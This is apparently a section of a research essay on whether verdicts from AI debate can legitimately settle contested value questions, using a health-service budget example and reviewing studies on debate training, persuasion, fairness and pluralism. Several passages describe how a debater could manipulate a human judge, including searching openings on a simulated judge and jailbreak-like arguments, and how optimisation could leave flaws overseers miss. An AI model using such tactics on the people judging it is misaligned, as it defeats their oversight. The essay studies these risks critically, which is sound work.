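Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a model on the verdicts of two-sided debates about contested values and then checks how its own answers have changed. A related paper, *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), trains several agents together on 1,100 generated value conflicts, ranging from professional dilemmas to small everyday choices, but its agents practise negotiating rather than defeating an opponent before a judge.

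De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) ran the closest experiment, in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that, as formally encoded, no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. They combined each dilemma with each of five ethical frameworks, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. For each combination, a small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments and compared every pair of arguments in both orders, for a total of 56 judgements. Arguments that won more comparisons earned more reward.

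The same model did both the writing and the judging, and its judging changed as it trained. This is about as close as training can come to rewarding a model for matching its own preferences. If such training always strengthened a model's prior moral doctrine, the effect should have appeared here.

The model changed mainly in manner. It wrote "must" and "should" more often, gave fewer reasons beginning with "because", and hedged less. The change was similar under all five frameworks, and the researchers found no sign that the model had committed to one of them.

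They also tested the model on questions outside its training:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect replies to requests for advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a dispute | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picks the accepted moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

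The first row comes from the ambiguous dilemmas in MoralChoice, which Carro and colleagues also used. After training, the model answered these dilemmas more consistently, even though they are the kind of question on which people disagree. Its judgement was no better by the other measures, and it was slightly worse on fables. Testing only for consistency would have made the training look successful.

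It is unclear whether this counts as amplification. The model's answers became more stable, but the reported results don't show whether they moved towards the answers it had favoured before. The design also made such a move less likely, because each argument was compared only with others written for the same dilemma under the same framework. A Kantian argument was never compared with a utilitarian one, as a judge would have to do in a debate over the health service's budget. The model was also small, and the researchers trained it only once in each configuration.

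In a direct test, researchers would record a model's answers to a few hundred contested questions, train two copies on debates about those questions, and then ask the questions again. One copy's judge would lean towards the model's original answers, and the other's would lean against them. If both copies moved further in the direction of the original answers, the debaters' own view would be driving the change. If the copies moved in opposite directions, the judges' leanings would be driving it.

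## Whether a debate verdict can stand for what people endorse

Such a test would show whose leanings the training had strengthened, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to accept the verdicts. Suppose the health service adopts a debate's verdict in favor of funding many cheap treatments, and a patient who needs a costly one asks why a contest between two copies of a model should decide this. The health service could answer that the verdict is correct, that the public agreed to decide this way, that the procedure was fair, or that the patient can challenge the decision.

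Political philosophers have defended the authority of states and laws on similar grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. For the sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate when people believe it is. On a normative account, it is legitimate only if it meets a standard that justifies its power, whatever people believe. John Rawls argued that legitimate institutions can still be unjust. The patient might therefore have to accept a verdict she thinks is wrong, as voters on the losing side accept an election result.

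### Correctness

Joseph Raz's version of the correctness ground is comparative. He argued that an authority is justified if people follow the reasons that already apply to them better by obeying it than by deciding for themselves. For example, most people get the dose of a medicine right more reliably by listening to a pharmacist than by reading the research.

Debate has some claim to this kind of authority on factual questions. In their 2026 follow-up, Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected far more of people's beliefs than it reversed, while consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate.

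In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell explain why debate might do something similar for values. People often answer direct questions badly, even about what they want, because of bias, lack of time, or lack of knowledge. For example, judging whether an injury amounts to malpractice may require knowing both medicine and law. Irving and Askell want the answer a person would give without these limits, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Debate might get closer to it than a survey because a judge can follow arguments they could never have thought of.

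Irving and Askell expect debate to make strong judges less biased if they are willing to correct a bias once someone points it out. Weak judges would become more biased, because they would reward arguments that appeal to their bias. Irving and Askell suspect that a threshold of ability separates the two cases, though they call this only an intuition. They also hope to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with the amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals.

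Irving and Askell assume that debaters care only about winning, which leaves out the debaters' own views. On that assumption, the judge's weaknesses are the main thing that can distort a fair debate. But if models argue better for the side they already favour, a strong judge could weigh every argument correctly and still pick that side more often.

When the model's prior view decides the outcome, the verdict is only as likely to be correct as that view. By Raz's standard, people should still follow the verdict if the model's view matches their reflective judgement more often than their own first reaction does. But that would be a reason to trust the model rather than the debate, and nobody can measure how often the model's view or people's first reactions match their reflective judgement.

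Irving and Askell point out that any alignment scheme is both a way to train a system and a proposed definition of being aligned. If no one can observe reflective equilibrium directly, people may start to treat the outcome of debates as the definition of what they value. Anything that biases the debates would then change the definition too, and people would have no independent standard for detecting the error.

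Irving and Askell expect some disagreement to remain after reflection. In those cases, they want the system to choose an action that is reasonable on every view, or to return the question to people for more deliberation. They accept that this isn't always possible, since a driver whose brakes fail has to swerve one way or the other. For long-term safety, they think doing nothing is usually an acceptable fallback. That seems right for a decision about releasing a dangerous technology. It works less well for a health service, because a delay keeps last year's budget in force, which already favours some patients over others.

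### Whether reflection leads to one answer

The correctness ground also assumes that reflection has something to find. Wei Dai questioned this in 2025 comments on the UK AI Security Institute's safety-case sketch. Dai's earlier essay on the nature of philosophy drew on the 2018 debate paper.

Dai's first worry was that judges in a debate would face questions unlike any they had considered. People handle unfamiliar questions by doing philosophy, which is slow, and a judge who has to answer quickly may just be confused. A debater might also find an argument that works on a human judge the way a jailbreak works on a chatbot.

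He then argued that the conclusions human philosophy reaches depend on the path it takes. People accept mistaken ideas and are hard to talk out of them. He gave the example of Western philosophy, which split into analytic and continental traditions. Even within the analytic tradition, philosophers confidently disagree and rarely persuade each other. Dai hopes that people make progress over time if left to themselves, but he thinks the process is fragile and "probably can't withstand much external optimization pressure."

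A small calculation shows why pressure matters. Suppose a judge would end up favouring the cheap treatments after 60% of the possible openings to a discussion, and the costly ones after the other 40%. A debater for the costly treatments tries five random openings on a simulation of the judge and uses one that works. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, and the judge would then sincerely endorse a conclusion that the debater had chosen.

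In a debate, the opponent can search for openings too, and the two efforts may cancel out. Another commenter expected a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" instead of two debaters conveying subtle truths. Even if the two sides were evenly matched, we wouldn't know what the judge would have concluded without the manipulation. And if both debaters hold the same view and argue for it more effectively, the side defending that view has an advantage.

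*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a related problem in AI-generated safety research, where optimisation leaves mostly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Training debaters to win could similarly leave moral arguments with flaws that judges don't notice.

Irving had already broadly agreed with Dai's first worry but was more optimistic about working around it. He thought people could get by with imperfect philosophical theories, just as Newton's physics is wrong but still reliable across a wide range of conditions. He hoped that his proposal in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* would help people recognise when a question was still out of reach, though he was not fully confident of this. Dai objected, in the same comment as his point about path dependence, that we can see that our formal theories fail on some questions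 but can't say exactly where they hold. He also asked what would happen to an AI that had to answer every physics question with Newton's theory while adversaries looked for its mistakes.

Irving answered that people can have some idea of a theory's limits before they have a better theory. Physicists, for instance, knew the energies and distances at which they had tested Newton's theory. On some philosophical question, AI systems might understand a better theory that people cannot yet follow. Debate could still establish that the human theory doesn't settle the question, which is easier than teaching people the better theory. People then couldn't use everything their AI systems know, but Irving thought this was acceptable unless success required the better theory, for example in a contest between rival AI systems.

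Irving's approach would give an honest result on many contested questions, which is that the arguments don't settle them. But whether a question is settled is also open to debate, and a model that favours the cheap treatments may argue more effectively that the case for them is conclusive than that it remains open.

Martín Soto, then a technical adviser at the institute, thought Dai had combined two separate problems. In the comment mentioned earlier, he distinguished questions with a true answer from those that people can only settle by deliberating, and he put ethics in the second group. He sympathised with the fear that humanity could lose most of the future's value by choosing the wrong kind of moral deliberation, but he called this problem "totally orthogonal" to making debate work technically.

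Soto is right about the use the institute had in mind, which was AI safety research with value judgements excluded. A method can be good at finding errors in code even if no one has settled how to deliberate about ethics. It is harder to keep the method separate from that question once developers use debate on value questions, because debate is then a form of moral deliberation. Its rules about who speaks, for how long, and who decides are choices about how to deliberate.

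Iason Gabriel (2020) gives a more general reason for doubt in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, where he rejects the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values they like later. For instance, reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise total reward, so it may fit a moral theory about maximising happiness more easily than one about rights that nobody may trade away. Likewise, a training method that rewards winning arguments may favour values that are easy to defend in three short turns.

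### Consent

People can agree to be bound by a decision without knowing whether it will be correct. John Locke held that political authority depends on the consent of those subject to it. In Locke's account, Rawls distinguished the consent people give when they set up an authority from the consent they continue or withdraw as they see how it performs. Locke also thought that no agreement could legitimize an authority that set aside natural law.

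This ground can hold even if the model's prior view decides every case. Two companies might appoint an arbitrator whose opinions they both know, and each would have to accept the result. Likewise, the public could vote to follow a model as an adviser after reading its positions on health spending, much as voters choose a party with a manifesto.

A debate looks like an open contest, so people who agree to one expect to hear two sides on equal terms. They have not agreed to a debate in which both debaters share one view and argue better for it. With the sincerity advantage used in earlier examples, the side the model favors would win 58% of debates on an evenly balanced question. People can hardly consent to that advantage unless someone tells them about it, and no one has measured it for most models.

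Consent also gets weaker as the decision affects more people. The traveller in the holiday example can ignore the verdict and fly to Alaska, but patients can't easily leave a national health service. Someone who receives an ordinary reply from a debate-trained model may not know that debates shaped it, so their continued use of the model is weak evidence that they accept the procedure.

### Fairness

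Gabriel argues that even someone who discovered the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else of it by evidence and reason, because people reasonably hold different beliefs about value. Building the theory into a powerful technology would impose it on those who reject it, and could become a form of domination. He therefore considers three ways to find principles that people with different values could accept as fair.

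One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people already support for different reasons. Human rights are Gabriel's main example. Some people defend them because they believe human life is sacred, others because human rights promote welfare. But these shared principles tend not to settle contested questions. People may agree on a right to health care, but both of the health service's options provide health care, so that agreement doesn't help choose between them.

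Another is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably choose safe AI and some opportunity for human control. Because they don't know whether they will share the model's values, they would have no reason to accept a debate that favours the model's prior view, unless the model is more likely to be right. In that case, the defence of the procedure would again depend on correctness.

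The last approach is to combine people's views by voting or public discussion. Gabriel says that a democratic process can show that people have actively endorsed a principle, and that their endorsement makes it binding in a way a good justification alone does not. A debate transcript may contain an excellent justification for funding cheap treatments even if no one has endorsed funding them.

Gabriel wants the process to avoid giving any party an arbitrary advantage. AI debate appears to meet this condition, since both debaters have the same number of turns and the same word limit. But if the model happened to pick up one view instead of another from its training data, and that view wins more often as a result, the advantage is arbitrary in Gabriel's sense. On an evenly balanced question, a coin toss would treat the two sides more equally than a same-model debate. The coin toss would give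 no reasons, but neither side would have to wonder whether its opponents had influenced the result, as they could by training the model.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) separates the fairness of a procedure from the fairness of the structure behind it, which includes who set the system's objectives and who had a say in its development. In its example, an AI recommends job applicants from different groups at equal rates, but problems remain if applicants can't correct its results and disabled people had no part in building it. Similarly, a debate may follow its own rules perfectly even though the developer gave the model its view of health spending before the debate, without involving patients.

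Gabriel gives one reason to prefer argument to a poll. People in the past accepted serious injustices, and we are probably making similar mistakes, so he warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality. A good debate might expose such a mistake, while a survey would only record it. However, a model trained on present-day text and feedback may well reproduce the mistake, and it may argue better for the mistaken view than against it.

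### A right to challenge the verdict

The health service can still answer that the patient can appeal. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), people accept decisions when they can question them and get an impartial review, with an explanation and a remedy. The paper draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that acceptance depends on having a voice and experiencing neutrality and respect. It also draws on the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who argued that officials who must give reasons are more disciplined and easier to review.

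Debate seems well suited to this because it records the arguments on both sides, so the patient can point to a claim that was false or a consideration that nobody raised. But those arguments may not be the reason for the verdict. If the judge would have chosen the cheap treatments anyway, the patient could refute every argument in the transcript without changing the verdict.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* adds that an appeal contributes to legitimacy only if the second look is "more than theatrical." Repeating the same debate would fail this test, because it would look like extra care while strengthening the tilt toward the model's preferred side. With the illustrative values used earlier, that side wins 67% of debates before a judge who leans the same way. If the health service holds three such debates and follows the majority, and their results vary independently, that side wins about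 75% of the time.

An appeal to people who don't share the model's view could be a check. Of the grounds for a verdict's authority, this is the most likely to hold up if the debate is biased, because an impartial body could overturn an unfair verdict. Most of the authority would then come from the appeal body. Patients would also need to know they could appeal and have help doing so. Appeals wouldn't help people affected by a debate-trained model's everyday answers, because they have no verdict to appeal.

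### Agreement after a persuasive debate

Patients and taxpayers might read the debate and agree with the verdict. Their agreement would be good evidence that they endorse it if the debate revealed what they already cared about, but weaker evidence if the debate created the agreement.

Conversations with AI can change people's moral judgements for at least two weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed one version of GPT-4o to follow moral rules, such as never intentionally sacrificing someone, and another to aim for the best overall outcome. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them alone once more.

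Half of the dilemmas described a harmful act that would do more good than harm, and the other half a similar act with less benefit. By comparing the answers, the researchers could separately estimate how much each person cared about avoiding harmful acts and about outcomes. People became more concerned with rules after talking to the rule-based chatbot and more concerned with outcomes after talking to the outcome-based one. Right after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their concern for rules and 0.98 in their concern for outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. The conversations were short, averaging about two and a half exchanges per dilemma.

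The second experiment tested whether the change affected opinions on policy. Some of the 274 American participants discussed the dilemmas with one of the two chatbots, while a control group judged them alone. All of them then considered 11 proposals that the chatbots had never discussed, including compulsory organ donation and legal euthanasia. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot, by making people more concerned with rules, lowered their willingness to vote for all 11 proposals. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect. These estimates cover only one route of influence, not the total change in support, and they depend on assumptions about what caused what.

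Lyu and colleagues conclude that people internalised the arguments instead of just going along with the chatbot. This makes it harder to decide whether their agreement counts as endorsement, because they seem to have meant what they said, even though what they said depended on which chatbot they got.

The study has limits as evidence about debate. Each participant heard from one chatbot defending one approach, which is closer to consultancy than to debate, and an opponent might have reduced the effect. The final test used the same 20 dilemmas, so some people may have remembered their earlier answers. Changing one's mind after a good argument can also be what reflection should achieve, and the experiments can't distinguish that from being steered.

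People's agreement with a debate's verdict is weaker evidence that they would endorse it on reflection when the debate also persuades many people who wouldn't. Suppose half the public would endorse the cheap treatments on reflection. After a debate that favours those treatments, 90% of that half agree with the verdict, and so do 30% of the other half. Someone who agrees then has a 75% chance of endorsing the treatments on reflection. If the debate instead persuades 75% of the other half, that chance falls to about 55%, barely above the 50% for the public as a whole.

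Researchers can't observe reflective judgements, but they can test whether agreement depends on the model by randomly assigning people to debates run by two models with opposite prior views. Suppose 80% endorse the cheap treatments after watching the model that favours them, and 45% after watching the model that doesn't. At least 35% of people would then answer differently depending on which model they watched. At most 45% would endorse the cheap treatments either way, and only their agreement could count as support for the verdict. It still might not match what they would think after longer reflection.

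### When a person signs off the decision

A developer might try to avoid these problems by leaving the final decision to a person. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, studied how the public sees such arrangements in court. In two experiments, 7,651 people evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say.

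People generally see decisions by machines as less fair than decisions by human judges. NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a notice for a talk on the research, describes a comparison of thorough and brief human reviews of an algorithm's recommendation. Adding a human reviewer removed the gap in perceived fairness, even when the reviewer barely examined the recommendation.

Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people viewed legal decisions made jointly by a human and an AI much like human ones, and rated AI judges as less fair. But joint decisions may not be viewed this way in every setting. In an online experiment with 224 people about ethically sensitive decisions, joint decisions scored lower on procedural justice than those made by either a human or an AI alone.

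Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. Their experiments measured legitimacy in Weber's sense, meaning whether people perceive a process as legitimate. Perceived fairness is useful when it tracks the quality of the process, because people then stop trusting bad procedures. If people trust a glance from an official as much as a thorough review, an institution that wants public acceptance has little incentive to conduct thorough reviews.

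Debate could make human-washing easier. Henning and Langenbach found in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer, and every debate produces a transcript full of reasons. A health official might skim the transcript and approve a verdict in favor of cheap treatments, and the public would see arguments on both sides and a human signature. If the official approves 95 of every 100 verdicts this way, the model and its judge have in practice made those 95 decisions, and the official has taken responsibility for them without forming a view.

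Adding a human reviewer closed the fairness gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference in their summary of the results. People with less reason to trust human judges may be less reassured when one is added. The philosopher Tommie Shelby has argued that institutions often lack legitimacy for oppressed minorities because those minorities rightly see the social order as unjust. An average fairness rating could therefore hide doubts among the people with the most reason to ask who is deciding for them.

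## One verdict for people who disagree

An average fairness rating at least draws on answers from many people, while a debate verdict only picks one of two positions. If the health service announces that the case for many cheap treatments has won, patients don't learn how close the debate was, how many people would have decided the other way, or what the service should do if the sickest patients ought to come first. The verdict also leaves out compromises. Many people on both sides might have accepted spending a third of the money on the costly treatments, but neither debater had a reason to propose it.

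Most of this loss is harmless on a factual question, because the arguments for a wrong answer have little further use. But people who hold the losing side's values on a contested question still have to live with the decision.

### Three ways to represent disagreement

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways for an AI system to be pluralistic, meaning able to represent diverse values and perspectives.

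An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it.

A steerable model answers faithfully from an outlook someone has chosen. If asked to put the sickest patients first, it would work out what that implies for the budget without returning to its own view.

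A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population does. If 60% of the public favour the cheap treatments, the model recommends them 60% of the time.

A debate transcript comes closest to the first aim, because it contains a case for each of two answers. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) measure this aim in two ways. Coverage is the share of people's positions that the model presents, and validity is the share of the positions it presents that people support. Suppose the public seriously supports four ways to spend the money: cheap treatments, costly ones, a fixed split between them, and a lottery among patients. A debate between the first two has 100% validity but only 50% coverage.

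The two cases in the transcript may also be unequal. *POW* (2025), an audit of which political positions language models will argue for, found that most models would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for ones combining right-wing economics with social liberalism. The range of positions that Meta's Llama models would argue for grew between versions 2 and 4, but only to about half of the political space.

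Even a willing debater may defend a position for reasons that its supporters don't share. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected judgements on 500 moral cases from people and models, along with their reasons. The models often agreed with the majority but gave different weight to considerations such as harm, promise-keeping and what someone deserves. A patient who thinks the sickest have the strongest claim might not recognise her own view in a debate where her side talks mostly about medical innovation.

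A single verdict can't show a range or a spread of views. It can serve the second aim if someone tells the judge to decide from a stated outlook. It then means only that this answer follows from that outlook, and people who reject the outlook can ignore the verdict.

But a judge can respond to such an instruction without following it faithfully. Suppose 80% of people who put the sickest first favour the costly treatments, and the judge already chooses them 70% of the time. If the instruction raises that to 100%, the judge has moved in the right direction but is now 20 points away from those people instead of 10. In the COVID-19 debates described earlier, AI judges imitating particular people agreed with them no more often than a judge without a persona.

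A single verdict can't be compared with how opinion divides in a population, but repeated debates give a win rate that can. If one side wins 70% of debates, though, that rate depends on the debaters, the judge and the randomness in their replies, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the share of people who hold the view.

### The gap between verdicts and opinion

With two answers, this mismatch is easy to measure. If a share *p* of the public favours an answer and a share *v* of the verdicts go to it, the gap is |*v* − *p*|. For more than two answers, researchers use the total variation distance,

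TV = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|,

which adds up the differences between the two sets of shares, *P* and *Q*, and halves the total. With two answers it equals the simple gap.

Suppose the public splits 60 to 40 in favour of the cheap treatments, and repeated debates return the majority's answer 90% of the time. The gap between the majority's share of the public and its share of the verdicts is 30 points. If the model instead favours the minority's answer equally strongly, the debates return the majority's answer 10% of the time, and the gap is 50 points.

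In the first case, the answer that 40% of people prefer wins only one debate in ten. This mismatch is easier to overlook than the second because the usual verdict is also the popular one. Holding many debates and acting on the most common verdict would give the health service the same answer every time. The gap between verdicts and people's preferences would then grow to 40 points in the first case and 60 in the second.

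The gap measures how well verdicts reflect public opinion, not how good the decisions are. A coin toss would have a gap of only 10 points, but few people would call it a better way to think about health spending.

A small gap can also hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani give an example that also applies to the health service. Suppose 80% of younger people and 20% of older people favour the cheap treatments, and the two groups are equally large, so the public splits evenly. If the AI judges imitating each group had the two groups' views swapped, they would also split evenly. The overall gap would be zero, even though the judges were wrong by 60 percentage points for each group.

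*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap for models that answered moral questions directly. The researchers took 1,618 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole", the Reddit forum that Sachdeva and van Nuenen also used, and reworded them to make models less likely to recognise them. Each model judged each dilemma as many times as people had.

The average gap was 25 points for the best GPT models and 22 for a panel that mixed several models. Models did well where nearly everyone agreed, but where people were almost evenly divided, the gap rose to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel. On an evenly split dilemma, a 34-point gap means giving one answer 84% of the time. Models also drew on fewer values. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common.

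Reddit commenters are not a representative sample of the public, and these models weren't debating. Still, the same models would show these habits as debaters or judges. Russo and colleagues improved the match by 64.3% by giving models sets of values sampled from people's explanations, so the extra variety came from data about people.

Training may be part of the cause. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a model is first trained to predict text, which rewards it for giving answers about as often as people write them. Later training on human preferences doesn't reward this. When they compared models before and after this later training, almost all the models' answers had moved further from the survey answers of human populations. For one Llama 2 model, the distance from American answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. These are old models, but the 2025 results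 suggest that the problem persisted.

### Who gets the kidney

Some of a health service's choices can't be split, such as which of two patients should receive a single available kidney. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) took data from earlier studies in which people made this choice, and gave language models the same kind of choice.

In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Across 14 pairs, 17.31% of people's answers went to the less popular patient. The models each answered the whole set 60 times and departed from their usual choice in only 0.24% to 6.19% of answers. Asking one model the same question repeatedly therefore showed little about how much people disagreed.

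The researchers then used pairs from another of the earlier studies, some designed to be clear-cut and others to divide people. When one patient was better placed in every respect, over 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. On the divisive pairs, most models often preferred the patient that the majority of people had not chosen. These models gave more weight than people did to expected years of life gained and to how many hours the patient would work after the transplant, and less to how long each patient had waited. This resembles the 50-point case above.

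People also weighed considerations against each other. They generally preferred younger patients, but might choose an older one if the younger one drank heavily and had a serious health condition. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and two other models always chose the lighter drinker.

When the choices included flipping a coin, people chose that option across most of the scenarios, and models hardly ever did. Rewording the option, for example as "Both patients deserve the kidney", made little difference. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge in the 2025 debate experiment, left the choice open more often than the other models, but still much less often than people. A debate judge told to pick a winner doesn't have this option.

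Training on 3,960 human decisions helped in part. One model's accuracy at predicting individual choices rose from 58% to 77%, and models that had never flipped the coin began to do so. But they seemed to learn how often people hesitate without learning what makes them hesitate. More than 60% of their coin flips were on cases the person had decided, and they missed more than 75% of the cases on which the person had flipped.

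### Groups that start out alike

Several agents talking together might represent disagreement better than one model answering alone. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, tested this with 1,980 runs of five agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people meet to discuss public policy. A third of the runs had no discussion, as a baseline.

Flechtner used the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for human assemblies. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank some policies, before and after the discussion. For each pair of participants, the index compares how similar their ratings are with how similar their rankings are:

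DRI = 1 − (2/*n*) Σ |*ρ*(considerations) − *ρ*(policies)|,

where *n* is the number of pairs and *ρ* is a correlation. Two people who disagree as much about the considerations as about the policies get the top score of 1. If their ratings correlate at 0.8 but their rankings at only 0.2, they score −0.2, because something other than those considerations seems to be driving their choices. A group can therefore improve without reaching agreement, which makes the index more suitable for contested questions than counting votes.

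The agents' discussions scored almost as high as people's on a four-point scale of how respectful and well-justified they were, averaging 2.94 against 2.98. But even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, the agents' index rose by only about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. The largest gain was on a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, and the index fell on some contested topics, including Swiss healthcare reform. With only 12 topics, results for any one of them are uncertain.

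The agents also began with about a third of the diversity of views found in the human groups. Mixing model families raised this to about half. Flechtner set the sampling temperature to zero, which reduces variation and may explain part of the shortfall.

In a smaller pilot, Flechtner gave the agents personas based on real participants' views. The agents were then more diverse than the human groups, but the index still didn't improve. They moved closer together on the considerations but stayed about as far apart in their policy rankings, whereas people in the assemblies had moved closer mainly on policies.

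Flechtner describes agents that rarely defended incompatible positions. Two-sided debate would avoid that fault by making them disagree. But it doesn't supply the range of starting views that people bring to an assembly, and the judge, who has to choose a winner, doesn't need to connect one side's considerations with the other's.

### Statements built from people's own views

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, an AI system that mediates between people rather than arguing for a side. In groups of about five, participants each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to privatise the National Health Service. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The participants then ranked the best candidates themselves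 and criticised the winner, and the system wrote revised versions for another vote.

People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants working for a bonus, not professionals. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process, but did not change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions.

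Minorities did better than they would under a winner-takes-all verdict. They made up 29% of a divided group on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29, measured by where the text fell between the two sides. After criticism, the weight rose to 0.36. People's views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The model's prior view has less influence on the outcome here than in a debate, because the participants supply the opinions and cast the final votes. It could still affect the statements the model drafts. Tessler and colleagues looked for this and found no significant link between the side the statements leaned towards and the direction in which people's views moved, though this doesn't rule out a small effect.

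Flechtner objects that high rankings don't show that people reasoned together. The machine may only have produced wording that everyone could accept. This matters for the health service, which needs a budget as well as a statement. A group could unanimously endorse "treating patients fairly within our means" and still be as divided as before about whom to treat.

### When opinion is a poor guide

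All of this assumes that departing from public opinion is a fault. But some questions of value have better and worse answers, and a system that mirrors opinion will repeat the worse ones. In Irving's example, two résumés are identical except for the names. If a fifth of employers would prefer the white-sounding name, a model that matched employers perfectly would discriminate a fifth of the time.

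Sorensen and colleagues accept this. They note that a distributionally pluralistic model repeats common opinions even when these are harmful, and that a badly drawn range of reasonable answers presents weak positions as equal to stronger ones. They also ask whose opinions a general-purpose chatbot should match, since there is no obvious population to choose. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in the Habermas Machine, which can turn ill-informed or harmful opinions into an ill-informed or harmful statement.

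The résumé case is a good reason not to let opinion polls settle every question, but it is a weaker defence of debate verdicts. A 50-point gap between verdicts and opinion could mean that the arguments exposed a widespread prejudice, or that the model has an unusual view and argues well for it. Anyone defending the verdict therefore needs evidence other than the gap that the verdict is better. For the résumés, that evidence is a principle of equal treatment that even many prejudiced people accept. No comparable principle settles how to weigh a few very sick patients against many who are less ill.

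Someone still has to decide which views to exclude. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, would exclude those that deny other people equal standing or enable targeted harm. He wants whoever decides to name the excluded claim, give the reasons, record who made the decision and allow an appeal.

### Who chooses the two sides

Mushkani's main concern is the earlier choice of the question and the categories. He distinguishes outcome pluralism, in which a system produces varied answers, from procedural pluralism, in which the people affected have a say in that choice, and a system can have the first without the second.

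In one of Mushkani's projects, community groups helped train a model that generates images of public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. The project collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images and used majority votes to turn them into training data. People preferred the trained model's images but often judged two images to be equal. Mushkani argues that a neutral answer can reflect a balanced trade-off or a lack of evidence, and that forcing it into a choice between two options loses this information.

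The health service's question already contains such choices. "Many cheap treatments or a few costly ones" assumes a fixed budget and leaves out prevention, a lottery and negotiating lower prices. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, people can't select a view that nobody offers them. Suppose 55% of the public want the cheap treatments, 35% the costly ones and 10% a lottery. If a two-sided debate returned the cheap treatments 60% of the time and the costly ones 40%, the gap between its verdicts and public opinion would be only 10 points, yet the lottery would never win.

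Adding more sides creates a different problem. If the organisers divide the costly treatments into cancer drugs and drugs for rare diseases, and give each position equal time, the case for costly treatments gets two-thirds of the debate instead of half, even though public opinion hasn't changed. Tessler and colleagues chose a voting rule that prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, but a voting rule can't correct how someone framed the question.

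If the debaters chose their own answers, as in the 2018 design, the model would be making this decision. Two copies might both pick the cheap treatments, or choose an opponent that is easy to beat. Even the Habermas Machine started from questions that a language model drafted and the researchers vetted.

Mushkani thinks institutions can respect the need for pluralism and still make decisions. He proposes "provisional consensus", in which an institution acts, records the dissent and says what would make it reconsider. His evidence is limited to expert interviews and three of his own urban projects, and he has not tested whether his proposals lead to better decisions. But his distinction between being consulted and having authority applies to debate. The health service could publish its question and invite comments without having to change the question. Patients could then challenge the verdict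 on which treatments to fund, but not the assumption that the budget must stay the same.

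## Changes to the debaters and the exchange

Even if patients can't change the question, the health service could change how it runs the debate. It could tell the judge which side the model favours, change the order of speaking or bring in different debaters. Researchers designed most of these changes to make verdicts on factual questions more accurate. On a contested question, the changes should be judged by whether they stop the model's prior view from deciding the outcome.

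### Telling the judge which side the model favours

Carro and colleagues suggest telling human judges that models argue better for what they believe, but they haven't tested this. To try it, the health service would ask the model its question several times in different wordings and give the judge the model's usual answer. Sometimes the answers would vary too much to show a stable view, and the service would have nothing to report.

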